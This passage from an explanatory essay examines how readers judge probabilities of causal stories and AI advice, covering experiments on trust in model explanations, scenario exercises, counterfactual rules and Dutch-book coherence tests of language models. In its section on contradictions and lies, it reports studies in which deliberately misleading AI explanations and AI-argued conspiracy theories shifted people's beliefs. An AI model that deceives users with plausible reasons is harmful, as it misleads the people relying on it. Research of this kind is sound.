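The participants had no information to suggest that the cause of the defaults mattered, so the Markov property should have held and the ratings should have matched. But people rated the link about 7 points higher in the chain than by itself, and about 9 points higher than when the defaults had two separate effects. The researchers suggest that the middle event of a chain looks like part of a mechanism, which people trust more than a bare association. The evidence for this is thin. Both differences are statistically significant, but the Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, were 0.86 and 0.71. Values below 1 favour no difference, though these do so only slightly.

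Three language models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Luminous Supreme Control, gave the link an average of 68 in the chain, 55 alone, and 65 when the defaults had two separate effects. Most of the increase may therefore have come from the mention of another event rather than from the chain itself. The models rated the link higher in the chain than in the two-effect version mainly at high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 did not rate it higher in the chain. All three models are now several generations old.

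The effect in people, if real, is modest. If the owner adds 7.5 percentage points to each of the last three links in the bakery story, where each cause has its own cause in the chain, the probability of the whole path rises from 1.8% to 2.9%. Stronger links alone would not make the story seem likely unless the reader also failed to multiply their probabilities.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

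The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments read a sentence or two from a researcher. People who consult an AI advisor read paragraphs of fluent reasoning, and they have to judge the answer partly by that reasoning. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, with two possible answers to every question. An invented model called Theta supplied an answer, which was right half the time. Sometimes a paragraph of explanation followed, written by ChatGPT, and sometimes links to sources. These are the results when there were no sources:

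| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67% | 78% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78% | 83% |
| Rating of the justification when right (1 to 7) | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| Rating of the justification when wrong (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question when right | 71% | 28% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question when wrong | 65% | 28% |

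Readers rated the reasons for wrong answers as highly as the reasons for right ones, and either kind removed most of their desire to ask further questions. The explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by less than five points, but agreement was already high because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Theta was also far less accurate than the real models of its time, so people who trusted it as much as ChatGPT trusted Theta too much, but did not necessarily trust AI in general too much.

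### Longer answers and longer chains

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people could barely tell models' correct answers from incorrect ones when they read the models' ordinary explanations. In the study, 301 people each saw a model's answers to 40 quiz and exam questions and rated how likely each answer was to be correct. Across pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, people rated the correct one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time.

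In a second experiment, with 179 of these participants, the team varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

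Detail affects how people judge opinions as well as factual claims. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge factual claims and statements of opinion before and after reading an AI response. They varied how many facts, statistics and citations the response contained and how confident it sounded. Detailed, moderately confident responses changed people's beliefs the most. Very confident responses also changed beliefs but were less effective at getting people to switch sides. Toning down a detailed answer may therefore do little to make it less persuasive.

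None of these experiments tested how people judge a whole causal chain as links are added. Longer advice doesn't always mean a longer chain. Another hundred words about the same five events leave the probability of the path unchanged, but a hundred words that add five more events almost certainly lower it. Steyvers and colleagues' participants answered questions about physics and trivia, where the answer was already right or wrong and an extra sentence didn't add another uncertain event. Keshmirian and colleagues came closest, since they compared one link with two, but they asked only about the link that both versions shared.

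A direct test would present people with the same outcome through three, five or ten links, keep the number of words equal, and ask how likely the path is and how likely the outcome is. Until someone runs it, the claim that longer AI chains are more convincing is a reasonable guess based on two findings. Adding a single cause raised estimates for the flood and for the break in relations, and longer explanations raised confidence in AI answers. The guess could still be wrong, because people might well grow suspicious by the tenth link.

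### Contradictions, bad arguments and lies

People notice some faults in explanations. Three of the twelve explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Readers still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap.

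*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,192 Americans. Participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements as true or false, and could revise each rating after feedback from an AI. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw a reason, and about half of the feedback was deliberately misleading. False verdicts with reasons persuaded people more than false verdicts alone or honest explanations did. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably less susceptible to the deception.

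Deceptive explanations were less credible when the reason, even if true, didn't support the verdict. For example, one explanation defended a headline that the network Newsmax planned to expand by citing its support for Donald Trump and its hiring of his former campaign manager. Both could be true without any expansion. However, one of the paper's sample trivia items treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so people who believed that explanation were right. One faulty item is unlikely to explain the overall result, but it raises doubts about how well the others were checked. The explanations also came from GPT-3, an early model, and the researchers filtered them for quality.

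In both studies, readers had some defence against mistakes in reasoning. That defence is little help with the bakery story, because the story is unlikely but contains no mistake in reasoning.

### What makes readers more cautious

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources made people less likely to agree with Theta when it was wrong. Agreement fell from 78% to 68% when Theta gave no explanation, and from 83% to 77% when it gave one. The links were genuine and mostly accurate, and people who opened them did better, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Sources would help less with a forecast, because a link that supports a general causal claim can't show that the particular events in a story will happen.

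In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people gave much lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure" than to those that began "I am sure". The researchers then simulated an advisor that is honest about its doubts by selecting the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because they didn't know enough to find better ones. The bakery owner, by contrast, needs no expertise in wheat to decide against buying the oven if the advisor tells her that the story has a 1.8% chance.

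In the most recent of these experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a language model talked with 3,996 Americans about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, arguing either for or against it. The researchers concluded that people are not inherently less susceptible to misleading AI than to informative AI. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for it. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Models that complied were far less persuasive when instructed to give only accurate information. Such an instruction works by removing false claims, but an advisor could follow it and still tell the owner about the drought, the wheat and the rival bakery without mentioning the 1.8%.

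## Expert scenario exercises and rules for what-if arguments

A reader who distrusts a single persuasive story might ask the AI advisor for several. Businesses, armies and governments do much the same when they ask experts to imagine a range of futures, hoping that nobody will become too attached to one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested such exercises and found that experts who had imagined many possibilities in detail gave them probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

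### Support theory and unpacking

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains how this can happen. In this theory, people judge the probability of a *description* of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

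s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A and B are the only possibilities, the two answers add up to 1. That can change when people unpack a possibility into more specific versions. If A can happen in two separate ways, A1 and A2, the theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

The parts have at least as much support as the whole, because naming a part can remind people of it or make it easier to picture. "A fatal accident" brings less to mind than a list of car crashes, falls, drownings and fires.

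Suppose three equally strong candidates are running for mayor, and the evidence that each will win has a strength, or "support", of 1. To judge the first candidate's chance of winning, a voter compares her with "one of the others". If that phrase had its full support of 2, her chance would be 1/3. But if it brings to mind only half the evidence for the other two candidates, its support is 1 and the voter puts her chance at 1/2. The voter judges the other two the same way, so the three probabilities add up to 150%.

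This mistake makes the forecast worse whichever candidate wins. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Three answers of 1/2 score 0.25, and three answers of 1/3 score 0.22.

As with the flood estimates, a higher estimate after unpacking can be reasonable, but the estimates for the alternatives must together fall by the same amount. If the estimates add up to more than 100%, at least one is too high, though the total doesn't show which.

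### The missile crisis and the rise of the West

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied unpacking in three experiments on experts, published in 2001 in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*. The experiments dealt with counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different.

The first examined which experts take counterfactuals seriously. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, reports that specialists who put the most faith in general theories of world politics, such as nuclear deterrence, were the most dismissive of plausible counterfactuals. They were also the most likely to argue that if events had gone differently, later developments would have put history back on course.

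In the second experiment, foreign policy experts answered questions about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. One question was when some form of peaceful ending became inevitable, and another was when all the more violent endings became impossible. Both have the same correct answer, because the probabilities of peace and of its alternatives must add up to 1 at any moment in the crisis.

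Lebow reports that the experts thought a different ending was more likely when asked about the alternatives than when asked about peace, even though the two questions were almost next to each other. Support theory doesn't predict this gap when there are only two possibilities, so the wording of the question seems to matter as well as unpacking.

The third experiment covered a much longer stretch of history, the rise of the West. When experts imagined alternative histories, the probabilities they gave added up to well over 100%, and open-minded experts exceeded 100% by the most, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

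Lebow also describes a version of the missile crisis experiment with three groups of experts. The first group only judged how inevitable the outcome was. Before judging, the second group read about three moments when the crisis might have gone differently, and the third read about the same moments along with three arguments for why each was plausible. The more material the experts received, the less inevitable they thought the outcome. An AI advisor that lists several possible futures and defends each gives its reader much the same material as the third group.

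Tetlock and Lebow thought unpacking could correct errors as well as cause them. People who know how something ended tend to think it was bound to end that way and forget how unsure they once were. Lebow's examples are the peace between Egypt and Israel and the end of the cold war, which experts thought improbable beforehand and almost inevitable afterwards. Imagining other endings can bring back some of the lost uncertainty. It uses one bias to counter another, because people overrate possibilities they have pictured vividly. Lebow cites an experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people read invented accounts of what happened to patients after therapy. Readers judged those events more likely than people who hadn't read the accounts did, even when they knew the accounts were hypothetical.

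The sums alone don't show whether unpacking made the experts' judgement better or worse. A historian who gives the peaceful ending 100% and every other ending 0% is consistent but may be badly wrong about how close the world came to war. An expert whose probabilities add up to more than 100% is inconsistent, but her estimate for the violent endings could still be closer to the truth than the historian's zero. Unpacking is also a remedy with no natural stopping point, because each further scenario raises the estimates a little more, including those that were already high enough.

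### Scenario exercises on Canada and Japan

Tetlock's 2005 book also describes exercises about the future, in which he had political experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy, as consultants ask their clients to. According to a summary of the book on the economics site Econlib (2006), the probabilities the experts gave the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, they thought every outcome was more likely, and the average total for Canada was 158%.

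In Tetlock's explanation, the experts began with a vague idea, Canada's disintegration, and added details, such as Quebec seceding, the Atlantic provinces clinging to Ontario, and Alberta considering joining the United States. Each detail made the break-up easier to picture, and the experts found it hard to keep all the other possibilities in mind at the same time.

LeCompte reports that the exercise raised estimates more for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed as they were. More detail made the inconsistency worse. The effect was also stronger in specialists than in "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for experts judging a field outside their own. Specialists can probably imagine a scenario in more detail, because they know who the Alberta separatists are and what they want.

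Open-minded experts were again affected most. Tetlock borrowed the terms "foxes" and "hedgehogs" from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Foxes draw on many ideas and readily criticise their own, while hedgehogs explain most things with one big theory. Foxes did better overall in Tetlock's forecasting studies. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post on the book, gives average scores on a scale where higher is better and the average expert gets 0. Foxes scored 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025. In the scenario exercises, though, the foxes' scores got worse, while the hedgehogs dismissed anything that didn't suit their theory and their scores did not change.

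LeCompte reports that when experts were shown the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to go back to their forecasts from before the exercise, while foxes moved towards the proportions the exercise had given them. Suppose a fox first gave an intact Canada 80% and a break-up 20%, and after the exercise gave them 80% and 78%. If she scales those answers down to a total of 100%, the break-up gets 49%. Her numbers are now consistent, but she rates a break-up more than twice as likely as she first did without having learned anything new about Canada.

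The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on consistency. Econlib's summary says the exercise made the experts less accurate because it raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte rightly describes the evidence for this as limited. Canada stayed together, so anyone who had raised the probability of a break-up was bound to get a worse score. If Quebec had left, the same change would have improved their score. A break-up was plausible, since Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995. Two topics are too few to measure accuracy well, but the inconsistency doesn't depend on the outcome, because probabilities that total 158% are wrong whatever happens to Canada.

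According to LeCompte, Tetlock's experts generally overestimated the probability of change, and specialists did so more than dilettantes. This is another reason to expect harm from an exercise that mainly raises estimates of change, because it would make that error worse. Expertise may not offer much protection on questions like Canada's break-up. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. They found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders.

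A bakery owner runs a small scenario exercise on herself when she asks an AI advisor for five ways her rival might close and then rates each one.

### The case for scenario planning

People who run scenario exercises mostly offer them as a remedy for overconfidence. Someone who is sure of one future has to describe others and say what would lead to them. This aim is sensible because overconfidence is common and harmful. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* traces many foreign policy failures to officials being caught off guard, citing the Biden administration's failure to foresee how quickly the Afghan government would collapse.

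Tetlock's results count against scenario exercises as a remedy because the exercises seem to work on foxes, who were already considering other futures. The hedgehogs, who most needed to do so, dismissed the scenarios.

A better defence is that scenarios are for planning, and a plan can be useful even if nobody believes the scenario. Lebow mentions that New York City tested how its agencies would respond to widespread computer failures at the turn of the millennium. Officials were confident that the failures wouldn't happen, but they used the exercise to gather information about handling a complex emergency. The U.S. Army War College's *Counterfactual Reasoning* (2008), a guide for intelligence analysts, goes further and recommends asking what would follow if a possibility came about, instead of whether it is probable. The analyst first describes how the possibility could arise, then what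 happens between that time and the time of interest, and finally its consequences.

That is good advice for writing a plan, but deciding how much to spend on one requires a probability. A planner who sets a budget without estimating the probability still assumes one without noticing. If a disaster would cost 1,000,000 and has a 1% chance of happening, a measure that would prevent the whole loss is worth at most 10,000. If a scenario exercise has raised the estimate to 5%, the same measure appears to be worth up to 50,000.

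Chang and colleagues (2016) found more encouraging evidence when they studied the effect of training some participants in a forecasting tournament. The American intelligence community sponsored the tournament, and thousands of people estimated the probabilities of world events. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the training took less than an hour a year and covered either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. He calls it a rare exception, because there is little other evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions.

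Unlike Tetlock's earlier exercises, the scenario course guarded against the errors he had found in his experts. It taught forecasters to explore their assumptions, identify what drives events, and consider best and worst cases, but it also taught them that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100% and warned them against overpredicting change. Its success suggests that imagining several futures needn't spoil a forecast if the forecaster keeps the total at 100%. But it doesn't show that imagining them helps, because the rules about probability may account for all of the course's success.

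Training also explains only part of the success of the team that provided it. A class published by Edge (2015) lists training as one of four main reasons, along with recruiting the right people, letting them interact, and using an algorithm that made the combined forecasts more extreme. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues found that the better forecasters also knew more about politics and scored higher on intelligence tests.

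### Rules for a sound what-if

A forecast about Canada eventually meets the facts, but a claim about what *would* have happened never does. Its readers can judge only the argument. AI advisors make such claims too, for example when they tell someone that she would have kept her job if she had moved to another department. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, set out criteria for judging counterfactuals, and Lebow revised and extended them into a list of eight. An invented claim about an invented town shows how they work:

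*If the council of Aldmere had approved the harbour in 1846, the town would now be a city.*

Suppose the council rejected a shipping company's plan by one vote while two of the plan's supporters were at home with a fever.

**Clarity.** A counterfactual should state what changes (the antecedent), what results (the consequent) and which principles connect them. The antecedent here, one vote on one plan, is clear enough. "City" is vague without a population figure, such as 100,000. The connecting principles are missing. They might be that a harbour attracts merchants, merchants hire workers, and workers settle in the town.

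Lebow also wants anyone making a what-if argument to state what else would have had to be true. Some historians have argued that public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death in the fourteenth century. For these to work, Europeans would have had to understand that people could affect the spread of disease, and their rulers would have needed the power to restrict trade against merchants' wishes. Lebow considers both conditions unrealistic for the time.

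**Consistency between the parts.** The imagined change must not undermine the principles that connect it to the predicted result. If merchants would have come to Aldmere for its low port charges, but the company would only have built a harbour where it could charge high ones, the argument contradicts itself. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railways the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century, because people would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would almost certainly have built railways as well.

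**Harmless enabling conditions.** The change that makes the antecedent possible must not also rule it out. Imagining Aldmere without the fever would allow both supporters to attend the meeting. But the company may have made its offer because of the fever, promising the town clean water in exchange for land, and without that offer the council would have had nothing to vote on. It would be better to imagine that the two men recovered a week earlier.

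**A minimal rewrite of history.** The sociologist Max Weber held that a plausible counterfactual changes as little of the past as possible, because the more we change people's circumstances, the harder their behaviour is to predict. Having two men recover earlier is a small change, while replacing a council of landowners with a council of merchants would be a large one. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 is a famous real example. His car stopped in front of the assassin because the procession had taken a wrong turn, so we need only imagine that the drivers kept to the planned route.

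Lebow adds that a small change is no advantage if a long chain of further changes has to follow it. He prefers several small, realistic changes that lead fairly directly to the result.

**Consistency with theory and statistics.** The author should name the theories and findings behind the connecting principles, so that readers can judge those too. For Aldmere, she would need research on whether harbours made nineteenth-century towns grow. She should also compare her claim with what usually happened. If 200 similar towns built harbours and six (3%) became cities, she needs a reason to think Aldmere would have been among the six.

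**Number of steps.** Lebow warns against the conjunction fallacy and illustrates it with a story of his own, in which Mozart lives to 65 and this prevents both world wars and the Holocaust. Mozart develops a new style, other artists take it up, Romanticism loses influence, and politics changes as a result, so that nationalism stays weaker in Germany and Austria-Hungary. If each step has a 50% chance, the probability of the whole chain is about 3% with five steps and 0.4% with eight. The claim about Aldmere is true only if the company finishes the harbour, merchants come, their trade lasts, and the population passes 100,000. At 50% each, the probability is about 6%.

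Even if a particular counterfactual is improbable, history could still have turned out differently. If Mozart had lived longer, the world might well be very different today, but it could differ in countless ways, each of them improbable. Lebow therefore asks authors to say whether they mean one specific world, a group of worlds with something in common, or any world other than ours. "Aldmere would be different today" is much more likely to be true than "Aldmere would be a city", and "Aldmere would be a city of merchants" is less likely still.

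**Other effects of the same change.** We can't alter one thing in the past and hold everything else fixed. Lebow considers the claim that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The claim sounds reasonable because Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, but for the same reason he might well have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If that had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. In Aldmere's case, a new harbour might have ruined the port along the coast that bought most of the town's wool.

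**Later events that restore the original course.** Even if the change has its intended effect, something may undo it afterwards. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that, with better luck, the Spanish Armada of 1588 could have landed an army in England, and that the army would almost certainly have conquered the country. They add that the next Spanish king was far less capable and his empire was already overextended, so the English would probably have driven the Spanish out before long. Similarly, Aldmere could have become a city by 1880 and then shrunk back to a small town by now, if ships outgrew its harbour and the merchants moved away.

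Tetlock and Belkin also wanted a counterfactual to produce predictions that hold up against new evidence. The claim about Aldmere produces a prediction, because if harbours turned towns into cities, then towns that approved a harbour by one vote should generally have outgrown towns that rejected one by the same margin. Historians could check that, even though nobody can observe an Aldmere that built its harbour. Lebow did not include this requirement in his list, and he cites studies of Soviet foreign policy to show how hard it can be to meet. The two main theories, that the Soviet Union was expansionist and that it was defensive, were both too imprecise for evidence to refute.

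### How strict the rules should be

Other scholars would allow far fewer counterfactuals. The political scientist James Fearon accepts only those whose cause is close to the effect in time and, in some sense, in space. The psychologist Robyn Dawes accepts only those with reasonable statistical evidence for the connection. Lebow objects that such rules exclude many of the most useful counterfactuals, and that political science has few established regularities to draw on. He adds that supposed statistical patterns in international relations often reflect the ideology of whoever chose the cases.

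How strict the rules should be depends on what the counterfactual is for. Lebow values counterfactuals largely because they open people's minds to other possibilities, and for that purpose an improbable story about Mozart does no harm. He exempts what he calls miracle counterfactuals from most of the rules. One example is that if the Bosnians had been dolphins, NATO would have intervened to stop their slaughter. The premise is impossible, but it raises an uncomfortable question about whose suffering gets attention. Someone using a counterfactual to decide what to do next needs standards closer to Fearon's and Dawes's, because she will face the consequences if the causal chain is wrong. Lebow says his criteria can rule out poor counterfactuals but can't show that the rest are true.

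The historian Niall Ferguson proposed a different restriction, that historians examine only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. This would keep historians from inventing options that nobody had. But as Lebow points out, it would also rule out illness, accidents and impulsive decisions, which provide some of the most believable turning points. Under this rule, we couldn't ask what would have happened if Franz Ferdinand's car had kept to its route.

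Ferguson's own best-known counterfactual leaves many steps unstated. In *The Pity of War*, he suggests that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for a few weeks, continental Europe could have become something like today's European Union. According to Lebow, this assumes that Germany defeats France and then Russia, organises the continent in a way that benefits other nations, gets them to accept its dominance, fights no more wars in Europe, demands no more colonies, and becomes liberal and peaceful. Lebow says Ferguson gives no chain of reasoning to connect the German victory to this result. If we count only five steps (the two victories, the generous settlement, its acceptance and the liberal Germany) and give each an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is about 3%.

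## Whether a model's probabilities agree with one another

Tetlock could tell that his experts' probabilities for Canada were wrong without waiting to see what happened, because they added up to 158%. The same check works on an AI advisor. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, the chances of rain and of no rain must add up to 100%, and a path to an outcome can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Several groups have tested language models this way.

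### Bets that cannot lose

Suppose the bakery owner asks her advisor how likely the rival's customers are to switch to her bakery, and it gives 6%. The next day, in a new conversation, she describes the drought story and asks how likely the whole story is, and it gives 9%. At least one answer is wrong, because the customers switch whenever the whole story comes true, so the story can't be more likely than the switch.

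A bettor could profit from the mistake whatever happens. Suppose the advisor will buy or sell tickets that pay 100 if a given event happens and nothing otherwise, at prices set by its stated probabilities, so that a ticket on a 6% event costs 6. The bettor buys a ticket on the outcome for 6 and sells the advisor a ticket on the path for 9, gaining 3. If the whole story comes true, both tickets pay 100 and the payments cancel, so the bettor keeps the 3. If the customers come over for some other reason, the bettor collects another 100 and owes nothing. If they stay where they are, neither ticket pays and the bettor again keeps the 3.

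A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. Bruno de Finetti showed that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The bets are hypothetical, and the argument assumes that anyone who gives an event a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, at a price of 0.6, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) calls this the fair-price assumption. The guaranteed profit then measures how badly the probabilities disagree with one another.

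### Fourteen questions about a share price

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this measure to forecasts of share prices. They showed a model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next trading day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation (a typical day's movement) on either side. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, and the model answered a question about each one in a separate session, with no access to its other answers.

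In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave these probabilities:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The stock falls by up to one standard deviation | 0.4000 |
| It stays level or rises by less than one standard deviation | 0.3833 |
| Either of the above | 0.8167 |

The two separate events can't both happen, so their probabilities should add up to the combined event's probability, 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each separate event for a total of 0.7833 / 3 = 0.2611, and sell a third of a ticket on the combined event for 0.8167 / 3 = 0.2722. The combined event happens exactly when one of the separate events does, so the payouts always cancel and the bettor keeps about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

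The stakes are thirds because Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to 1. For n events with stated probabilities p1 to pn, a bettor chooses stakes b1 to bn, with negative stakes for bets against an event. The measure is the best result the bettor can guarantee:

guaranteed profit = max over stakes of min over outcomes of [b1(M1 − p1) + ... + bn(Mn − pn)]

Each M is 1 if its event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit is also the smallest amount such that moving each stated probability by no more than that amount can make them coherent. In the example, raising the two separate probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the combined one by 0.011 makes them agree. A profit of 0.01 therefore means that at least one answer must change by a percentage point or more to make the set coherent.

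The full study covered 100 stock-days (a stock on a particular date) from August to December 2025, 15 models and 365,100 queries. All but about 20,000 queries went to GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published. Andrews and Sarkar chose it partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials, and it was the most coherent of the 15 in the full study. Its average guaranteed profit was 0.0021, or about a fifth of a percentage point, and the profit reached one point on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199, about a hundred times as much. On a typical stock-day, at least one of its 14 answers would have had to move by some 20 points to make them coherent.

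The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, perhaps because nobody can predict a stock's next daily move very well. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in coherence and 32 in accuracy.

### Events that must happen together

Of these questions, the ones about joint events are the most like the bakery story, because the path of a causal chain is a joint event. Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks at once, then added 16 questions about what both would do, such as whether both would fall sharply. The added questions raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.0024, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's entire original score. Questions that linked several days had a similar effect.

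Adding a question can give a bettor new opportunities but can't remove old ones, so some increase was likely. Andrews and Sarkar therefore ran a comparison with the same number of questions in every set. In the linked sets, the joint events added up exactly to one of the single events, while in the others they were scattered and didn't. The linked sets gave a profit about 0.001 higher for two stocks and 0.002 higher for two days. This doesn't show that models find joint events harder to judge, because a linked set has one more equation to satisfy, and a model that made equally small random errors in every answer would also do worse on it. Either explanation has much the same consequence for the user, since a long causal story contains many such equations.

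### What changes the answers

Andrews and Sarkar also varied the query while asking GPT-OSS-120B about the same 14 events.

| Change to the query | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Adding how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Adding instructions for making the forecast | Much higher |
| Naming the company | Slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline about it | Much higher |
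| Asking about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Asking about all 14 events together | Almost none left |
| Averaging up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |

Averaging did little because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Its answers to different questions still disagreed with one another.

Personal remarks had the most striking effect. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a comment that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence about tenfold. A remark that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70% was among the worst. The same remark accompanied every question, so it could pull every answer towards 70%.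 If four mutually exclusive events each deserve 25% and the remark pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, each becomes 29.5% and the total rises from 100% to 118%. However, a tenfold increase on GPT-OSS-120B's average is still only about two percentage points, and Andrews and Sarkar did not try the remarks on other models.

Research outside finance gives some support to the near-perfect result from asking about everything together. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film would reach 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They used ten scenarios for each of three rules of probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios in almost every test. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4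 31B in one of 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that these models can apply the rules when the conversation includes their earlier answers, but have no fixed set of beliefs that carries over between conversations.

Jev, a TypeSafe model built for quick decisions by software, answers with probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities were no more consistent when it received all the questions together. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave it 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied, such as whether a passage supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. When the researchers asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and they exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Its probabilities for a label and for "not" that label should also add up to 1, but their total was off by 0.064 on average, whether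 the questions came in one request or in ten. A chatbot writes its answers in order, so it can take earlier ones into account. Jev may answer each question without regard to the others, but TypeSafe has not published its design.

Jev's probabilities add up to too much, as people's do when they unpack a possibility, but not every model errs in that direction. On the same items, Li and colleagues read Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities from its internal scores for its next word, and these added up to only 0.71. The model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When the researchers asked it to write its probabilities out, it leaned towards accepting both. Some of a model's incoherence therefore comes from how researchers obtain the numbers.

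### Conditional probabilities and chains

Checking a chain also requires conditional probabilities. Suppose the advisor gives the drought a 50% probability, gives the export restriction a 40% probability if the drought comes, and in another conversation gives both together a 25% probability. By the chain rule, the probability of both should be 20% (50% × 40%).

The bettor can exploit this too, and make a profit of 5 whatever happens. They sell the advisor a ticket on both events for 25 and spend 20 of that on two fifths of a ticket on the drought. If there is no drought, every ticket is worthless and the bettor keeps the remaining 5. If the drought comes, the partial ticket pays 40, and the bettor uses it to buy a ticket on the restriction at the price the advisor has set for that case. If the restriction follows, that ticket pays the 100 the bettor owes the advisor, and if it doesn't, the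 bettor owes nothing.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models on ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used a language model to help write others from news articles. They then combined questions, using GPT-4o to word the combinations, and asked a model each question separately. Their measure of disagreement is also a guaranteed profit, but it penalises disagreements more heavily when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. They counted a rule as broken if the disagreement was at least as serious as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite.

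The table gives six of the rules, with results for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

| Rule | Broken, forecasting-site questions | Broken, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| The same question in other words gets the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
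| P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% | 54% |
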